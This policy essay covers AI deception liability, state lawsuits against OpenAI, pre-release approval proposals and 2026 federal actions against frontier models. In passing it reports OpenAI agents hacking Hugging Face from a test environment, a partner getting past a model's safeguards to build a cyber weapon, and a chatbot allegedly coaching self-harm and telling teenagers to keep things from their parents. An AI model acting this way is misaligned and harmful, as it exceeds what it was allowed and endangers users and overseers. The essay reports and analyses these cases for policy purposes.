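In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies that state transparency laws create far more official material to check their claims against. Misleading people was already illegal, but these laws also make AI developers write down how they test their models, what data they use and what has gone wrong. An investor, a customer or an attorney general can compare those records with the company's advertisements, earnings calls and securities filings. A mismatch is evidence that one of the statements was false, and sometimes that the company knew it.

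Their main example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. State and federal rules required Cruise to report what had happened, but the public got the full account only after California suspended its permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed, finding that the regulatory record differed enough from Cruise's public statements to support claims of deliberate falsehood.

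The court also ruled that investors could sue over the description of the cars as "Level 4", because the engineering standard defines that term, but not over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that no safety driver sat inside. Few words in AI have such a fixed meaning, so it will often be harder to show that a chatbot company's claims conflict with its records.

A new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk. These summaries could be used as evidence of what executives knew, and an executive who had received one would find it hard to deny knowing about the risks it described.

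### What SB 53 requires and forbids

California's SB 53 creates several of these records. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a developer must publish a report with each new frontier model that includes the model's intended uses. This could weaken some defences that companies use in court. A company that lists health questions as an intended use can't easily tell a judge that its product is only entertainment, or that a user who asked about a rash was misusing it. But the developer chooses the wording, and may write something as broad as "general assistance".

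The same section forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. The rule doesn't name an audience, so it appears to cover an interview or an earnings call as well as an official report. The rule is therefore close to a duty of consistency, though on a narrow subject. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a catastrophic risk must involve particular kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers falls outside the rule.

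The rule exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators amended the bill to add that exemption and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers have to pay it.

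The public won't see some of the most useful records. The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) notes that incident reports and summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models are exempt from public records requests. A request for these records, like the one that revealed Tesla's answers to California's regulators, would therefore fail. The state could still make the comparison itself.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the law in releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group argued that if OpenAI found its own safety rules unclear, it should have clarified them before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about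 it. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The most serious incident so far was the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. SB 53 did not cover it, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 15 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. California's older consumer laws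 already forbid companies to mislead people, so the state doesn't need SB 53 to make that accusation.

### How deception law reaches marketing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was hurt. National Law Review mentions Operation AI Comply, the FTC's sweep against exaggerated claims, which included the case against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer".

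Later cases also concerned specific claims. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools, of overstating how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was 53% accurate in a test on general writing. Workado agreed not to make such claims without evidence.

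In December 2025, however, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, partly on the grounds that the order burdened AI innovation. That case mainly concerned what customers might do with the tool, whereas the Evolv and Workado cases concerned the companies' own advertising.

The FTC has also used its power to demand information. Pao and colleagues report that in September 2025 it ordered several makers of companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about their products' features, intended audiences and negative effects. The agency's main weakness is its limited power to make companies pay. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, although many states can seek penalties for one, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' losses.

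### The state suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also names Sam Altman personally. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, the maximum for 10,000 users would be $100 million.

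The complaint quotes OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers. It cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but don't mention that it makes mistakes, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also cites a claim that OpenAI's agent clearly surpasses people at realistic data science tasks.

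Some of these statements are more useful to Florida than others. A judge may well treat "core to our mission" as puffery. The data science claim is specific, but Florida tries to rebut it with a study in which chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. The study doesn't contradict the claim, because an AI system can be good at data analysis and bad at answering questions about news.

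Florida's allegation about testing is stronger. The state alleges that OpenAI presented its models as adequately tested, but gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation instead of months so that it could launch a day before a rival Google model. According to the complaint, OpenAI's safety staff later called the process "squeezed". If Florida proves this, it will be able to compare what OpenAI said with what it did for the same model at the same time.

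OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). An order to correct the marketing would fit a deception claim much better than an order to stop building models.

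On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, contrasted the claim that ChatGPT is safe with its "giving dangerous medical advice" and coaching people to kill themselves (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arkansas alleges that OpenAI hid safety risks, and it wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

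OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures describe typical teenagers, so they would help OpenAI against a claim that ChatGPT harms teenagers in general, but the states are mostly concerned with the vulnerable few.

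The labels that help companies in injury cases matter less in deception cases. OpenAI has told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Florida's consumer law covers "any good or service", so that argument wouldn't defeat the deception claims. Section 230 is also a poor defence for advertisements that OpenAI wrote itself.

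Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety, which shows how expensive such cases can become. Clay Calvert, the free speech scholar who defended chatbot output as speech, thinks other plaintiffs can probably use Florida's suit as a model, whether or not it wins (Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*).

### What a claim of power proves in an injury case

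A company's statements to investors can also help an injured person, but only with part of the case. Suppose a company sells an AI repair assistant. A user asks it how to replace a ceiling light, and it tells him to turn off the wall switch but doesn't mention the circuit breaker. He gets a shock, falls off his ladder and breaks a hip. The company tells the court that it supplies a conversational tool and couldn't have foreseen that anyone would rely on it for wiring. His lawyer finds three statements the company made to investors and one internal record.

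| Evidence | Was the injury foreseeable? | Did the company know of the risk? | Was the assistant defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will soon do every skilled job" | Barely relevant | No | No |
| "Two million people a month ask our assistant about wiring" | Strong evidence | It knew about the use, not the flaw | No |
| "Our assistant sometimes omits safety steps" | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Some evidence, but not proof |
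| An unused fix that cut missing breaker warnings from 4% of wiring answers to 0.1% | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, if tested before the accident | Strong evidence |

Claims of great power are the least useful to the user's case. They may support the idea that people will rely on a system, but they don't show that it is badly designed. A more capable assistant should, if anything, make fewer mistakes. To prove a defect, the user usually has to show that the company could have used a safer design, or that the assistant was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Advertising can shape those expectations, but a prospectus is less likely to, because few customers read one. The user also has to prove that the missing warning caused his fall.

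Florida is suing OpenAI for negligence as well as deception, and it uses both grand and specific statements. To show that Altman knew of the dangers, it quotes his 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and a 2019 announcement of Microsoft's investment that called AGI the most important technological development in history. Neither statement is about ChatGPT. Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which is much better evidence because it warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests.

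The technical report shows only that OpenAI foresaw the kind of danger, so it doesn't rebut OpenAI's defence that it couldn't have known the Florida State University gunman's plans. For many negligence claims, foreseeing the kind of danger is enough. A claim that OpenAI should have warned the victims or the police would depend much more on what it knew about the gunman.

### A duty to explain differences

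An explicit duty of consistency would go further than any of these rules. It should require a company to explain apparent conflicts between its filings, advertisements and court papers. Requiring all of them to agree would be a mistake, because it would punish companies for describing different products, times or properties.

Some financial regulation already works this way. Since 2003, an American company that publishes its own measure of profit has had to show the nearest standard measure and reconcile the two. In 2021, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission published a sample letter asking companies why their social responsibility reports contained more about climate change than their securities filings did.

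Under a similar rule for AI, Musk could still have predicted in January 2021 that Teslas would drive themselves that year. But Tesla would have had to tell investors that it expected its city-streets feature to remain at Level 2, as it had written to California's regulators a month before. Shareholders could then have asked him to explain the difference on the call.

Court papers are harder to include because a defendant may offer alternative defences, and whether a chatbot is a "product" is mostly a legal question. The duty should therefore cover only factual claims about what a system does. Even then, companies might object that the government was forcing them to speak. xAI is fighting a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge reasoned that customers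 could use the information to assess a model's quality. The same reasoning supports showing customers conflicting accounts of what a model can do.

### Vagueness, silence and forecasts

Critics can object that such duties produce boilerplate, and the Cooley lawyers' advice supports this objection. Pao and colleagues tell companies to look out for words such as "all" and "fully", and to prefer plain language that nobody can measure against a technical definition. Companies that follow this advice will make fewer false claims, but also fewer informative ones. The loss of information is small in advertising but matters more in safety reports. SB 53 limits the damage by specifying what those reports must contain, including the results of risk assessments.

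The more serious objection is that holding companies to their statements could discourage candour. OpenAI published GPT-4's weaknesses voluntarily, and Florida now quotes them against the company. Another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects companies that make honest mistakes about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't stop an injured person from using an accurate warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Securities law does give companies a reason to disclose, because hiding a serious risk from shareholders can be as costly as admitting it to customers.

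Legislators could reduce this problem without giving companies immunity. Under Food and Drug Administration rules, a drug maker can report a side effect without admitting that the drug caused it. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, a court could consider a report as evidence that the company knew of a danger, but the injured person would still have to prove the defect. Keeping the reports secret would also encourage candour, but then investors and customers couldn't compare them with what the company had told them.

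Some mismatches will be innocent. From January 2027, a developer must report a serious incident to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The first report may be wrong because engineers don't yet know what happened. A fair rule would let the company correct the report promptly and penalise the company only if it kept repeating the old version.

Honest forecasts need similar protection. Engineers and chief executives often disagree about the future, and a rule that made the company adopt its most cautious engineer's view would discourage useful predictions. Under a duty to explain differences, a chief executive could be as optimistic as before and wouldn't be liable merely because a forecast failed, but would have to say what the product could currently do.

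## Proposals for approval before release

A company that has to explain its claims can still release its product first. Some people want AI developers to get permission before release, as drug makers do. No American or European law requires this for a general-purpose model, but since June 2026 the US government has come close to requiring it in practice.

### What drug approval would mean for a model

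The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has studied what an AI regulator could borrow from the FDA. It thinks the FDA's power depends on controlling entry to the market, since a company can't sell a drug the agency refuses to approve. Fines worry the largest technology firms much less, because the firms can treat them as "little more than a budget line".

Before a company tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. The first phase usually checks safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. The second looks for an effect in up to several hundred patients. The third tests the drug on several hundred to a few thousand, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective, so an inconclusive result keeps it off the market.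 The FDA normally takes ten months to a year to decide, and it approves the drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. After approval, the company must report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

Monitoring after sale would be the easiest part of drug regulation to copy. California and the EU already require developers to report serious incidents, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it faster than a drug company can recall a drug from pharmacies. Deciding when a model has gone to market is much harder. AI Now points out that if the AI market includes every company that builds AI for its own use, Walmart counts as an AI company. But if the market includes only companies that sell AI, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months without approval.

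Internal use of AI models is a concern. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Drug law deals with the same problem by requiring permission before the first human trial. The equivalent for AI might be requiring permission to train a model, but then the regulator would have to judge something that doesn't exist yet. President Biden's order set a threshold based on computing power. AI Now objects that the threshold was just above the largest model then in use and ignored what people would use a model for.

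A drug trial also has to test a specific use. Researchers could give 2,000 people with high blood pressure advice from either a chatbot or a nurse, and compare the two groups six months later. That would be a proper trial, but it wouldn't show whether the same model helps a criminal write malware or encourages a lonely teenager's delusions. Nobody could run a trial for every use, because users keep inventing new ones. Doctors also prescribe drugs for uses the FDA hasn't approved, but in those cases a doctor has at least chosen the use.

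Nobody has agreed on what test result a model would need for approval. The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the people who will take it, and it may accept a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. But if testers get past a model's safeguards once in 10,000 attempts, that could be a serious failure, because a criminal who finds the trick can repeat it and share it. A regulator could instead ask whether a new model adds to the dangers of the models already on sale. That is easier to test, but once one dangerous model was on sale, every equally dangerous one would pass. Copying aircraft certification wouldn't solve this either, because it depends on written standards, and few exist for language models.

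### The 2026 framework and the forced withdrawal

President Trump avoided the problem of purpose by having agencies test models for one danger, hacking. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It required three agencies, including the National Security Agency, to design a classified test of models' hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The developer of such a model could then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*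 (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A contributor to Just Security pointed out that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one without relying on a statute. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an early analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted the order as a sign that the administration had little desire to regulate the industry.

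Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Alan Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). It restored access on 1 July.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and rival models also had. Anthropic was relying on the comparative test, under which a model should pass if it adds no new danger. The government hadn't published any test, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Fable had failed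 one.

The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends Fable a question never sees the numbers that make up the model. The department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law went that far. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

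Three days after that lawsuit, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

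Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues this at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He says that no single step created a licence, but that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

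The label fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI held back its model until officials agreed, much as an applicant waits for a licence. Commerce acted against Anthropic's models after their release, which is closer to a recall.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. He would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Some opponents of licensing also want Congress to act. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* treats the improvised system as worse than the regime modeled on drug approval that it has long opposed, and asks for a statute with clear standards.

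These events refute the claim that nobody can regulate AI, at least for models that stay on the developer's computers. But Anthropic faced consequences without knowing what standard it had failed to meet. The government showed it could control a developer, which is easier than holding one accountable.

### Amodei's proposals

Just before the Commerce Department acted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a power to block dangerous models. In June he compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, and called for "more serious and binding regulation", according to Quartz (2026). He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the Commerce letter provided little such protection.

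On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to testing and audits. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, so that AI doesn't improve itself faster than people can follow. The government could block training or release. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

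The waiting period addresses a weakness of the drug comparison because it begins when a developer wants to use a model internally, even if the company never sells it. The plan also needs a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous, and better access alone won't give evaluators one.

Amodei would keep injury lawsuits as well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. But he describes liability as depending on a failure to take reasonable care, a weaker standard than the strict liability some reformers want. Mowshowitz agrees with him about lawsuits and state laws but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

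### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan an obvious case. The plan's costs are fixed, so large laboratories can absorb them but makers of small custom models can't.

Suppose audits and resident evaluators cost a developer $20 million a year (the figures in this example are invented). That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Legislators can exempt the smaller company, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold. But a company just above that threshold would still pay about 4%, a hundred times the larger company's share, and it may be the larger company's most serious competitor. An exemption also leaves small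 models unexamined, including downloadable ones whose safeguards users can remove.

A waiting period might also help the leader, depending on details that Congress hasn't written. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. If every company must wait, the leader stays in front, but if only the most advanced models have to wait, the companies behind can catch up.

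The strongest evidence for the charge concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an industry letter against restricting them. OpenAI and Google signed after a few days, but Anthropic didn't, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Anthropic has never released such a model, so limits on them would hurt its competitors but not Anthropic. However, Anthropic says it opposes a ban, and its worry that nobody can recall these models once they are released is reasonable. A rule can also be justified even if it benefits the company that proposed it.

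AI Now is more concerned that the regulator could come to depend on industry fees. By one 2022 estimate, fees from drug companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. New York's planned fees for AI developers could create the same dependence. Taxpayers could fund the regulator instead, though legislators could then cut its budget.

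Sacks prefers to leave safety to the companies and the courts. In September he said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But in June he defended the government's order against Fable. He could support an emergency power and oppose routine approval without contradiction, but a company worried about the next emergency order will probably ask for permission anyway.

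### Companies that ask for rules

A developer that calls its product dangerous and asks for regulation doesn't seem to be trivialising it. On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. That would put the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

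But most of these requests concern future models and catastrophes, whereas companies use the "just a game" argument and similar ones in lawsuits over products people use now. OpenAI can ask for limits on superintelligence while telling a court that ChatGPT isn't a product. The requests show that not all of the industry presents AI as too trivial to regulate, but a company that makes them may still deny responsibility for a teenager's death.

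Specific bills are a better test than essays, because a company that supports a bill may soon have to obey it. The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI did on such bills.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024): safety duties for the largest models | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| Blocking state AI laws (2025) | Opposed a ban that came without federal rules | Asked the White House to shield developers from state laws |
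| California's SB 53 (2025): published safety frameworks | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Illinois's SB 3444 (2026): a liability shield | Opposed it | Backed it |

Anthropic's record is closer to its public position but does not fully match it. The changes it requested to SB 1047 included limits on the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. Two years later, Amodei asked for that kind of power. He may have changed his mind because models had become more capable.

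OpenAI's position has changed more. Altman told senators in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous". OpenAI has been much more enthusiastic about regulation in general than about the bills in the table, though a company can honestly support careful national rules and oppose a clumsy state bill.

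People who warn about danger can also be blamed for the government's response. After Fable was withdrawn, the AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the government's action, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### Whether a regulator could do the job

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written soon after Biden's order, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford examine four ways to regulate AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They ask whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether any agency could use them. Developers may be unable to collect the information a disclosure rule requires. A register based on the wrong criteria could list harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Licensing needs standards that work for any use of a model, and auditing needs auditors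 who are both competent and independent.

They illustrate a technical obstacle with a rule that would require every AI system to explain its decisions. No company could properly comply with it, because existing methods did not work well on the most advanced systems and experts disagreed about which methods to use. Requiring explanations could also make a system less accurate.

The scholars also warn that a rule may target the wrong thing. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had helped students without scientific training identify viruses that could cause a pandemic, and firms that might sell them the DNA. The Stanford group found similar information on Wikipedia. If terrorists can get the information elsewhere, regulating laboratories and DNA suppliers may work better than regulating models. The comparison with Wikipedia is out of date, because current models can help plan and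 carry out research as well as find information. The advice about DNA suppliers still holds, since a supplier that checks its orders gives some protection whichever model a terrorist uses.

Guha and colleagues recommended reporting of harmful incidents and public oversight of private auditors, but advised against a single new agency for all AI. The US government has since begun testing models for hacking ability, which weakens the objection that no agency can examine them.

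The courts could still limit a licensing agency. Since June 2024, American judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. AI Now notes that a law on a fast-changing technology needs some flexible wording, but companies can challenge whatever is vague. It advises Congress to give the agency express power to resolve such ambiguities. Requiring a licence to publish a model's files would also raise the same free speech objection as the export licences for encryption code, especially if officials could refuse a licence without giving reasons.

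### What a delay would cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Every approval system has victims like this, who die before a cure reaches them, and they are hard to count. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues against vetting on the grounds that practitioners can develop better standards through experience, while a licensing system tends to become rigid and protect established companies.

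Suppose a new model would save 1,000 more lives a month than the one it replaces, through better medical advice. If a review delayed its release by three months, 3,000 more people would die. If one model in 100 had a flaw that would kill 500,000 people, and the review always caught it, each review would save 5,000 lives on average and be worth the delay. If only one model in 1,000 had such a flaw, each review would save only 500 on average and do more harm than good. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so people who agree about the value of safety can still disagree about requiring approval before release.

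Developers replace models so often that a review as long as the FDA's might finish after the model was obsolete. A 30-day check for a few extreme dangers would be much less of a burden, and people could keep using older models in the meantime. But a short check can't establish that a model is safe for a lonely teenager, or that its medical advice is sound. Protection against those harms would still have to come mostly from the lawsuits, incident reports and deception laws.
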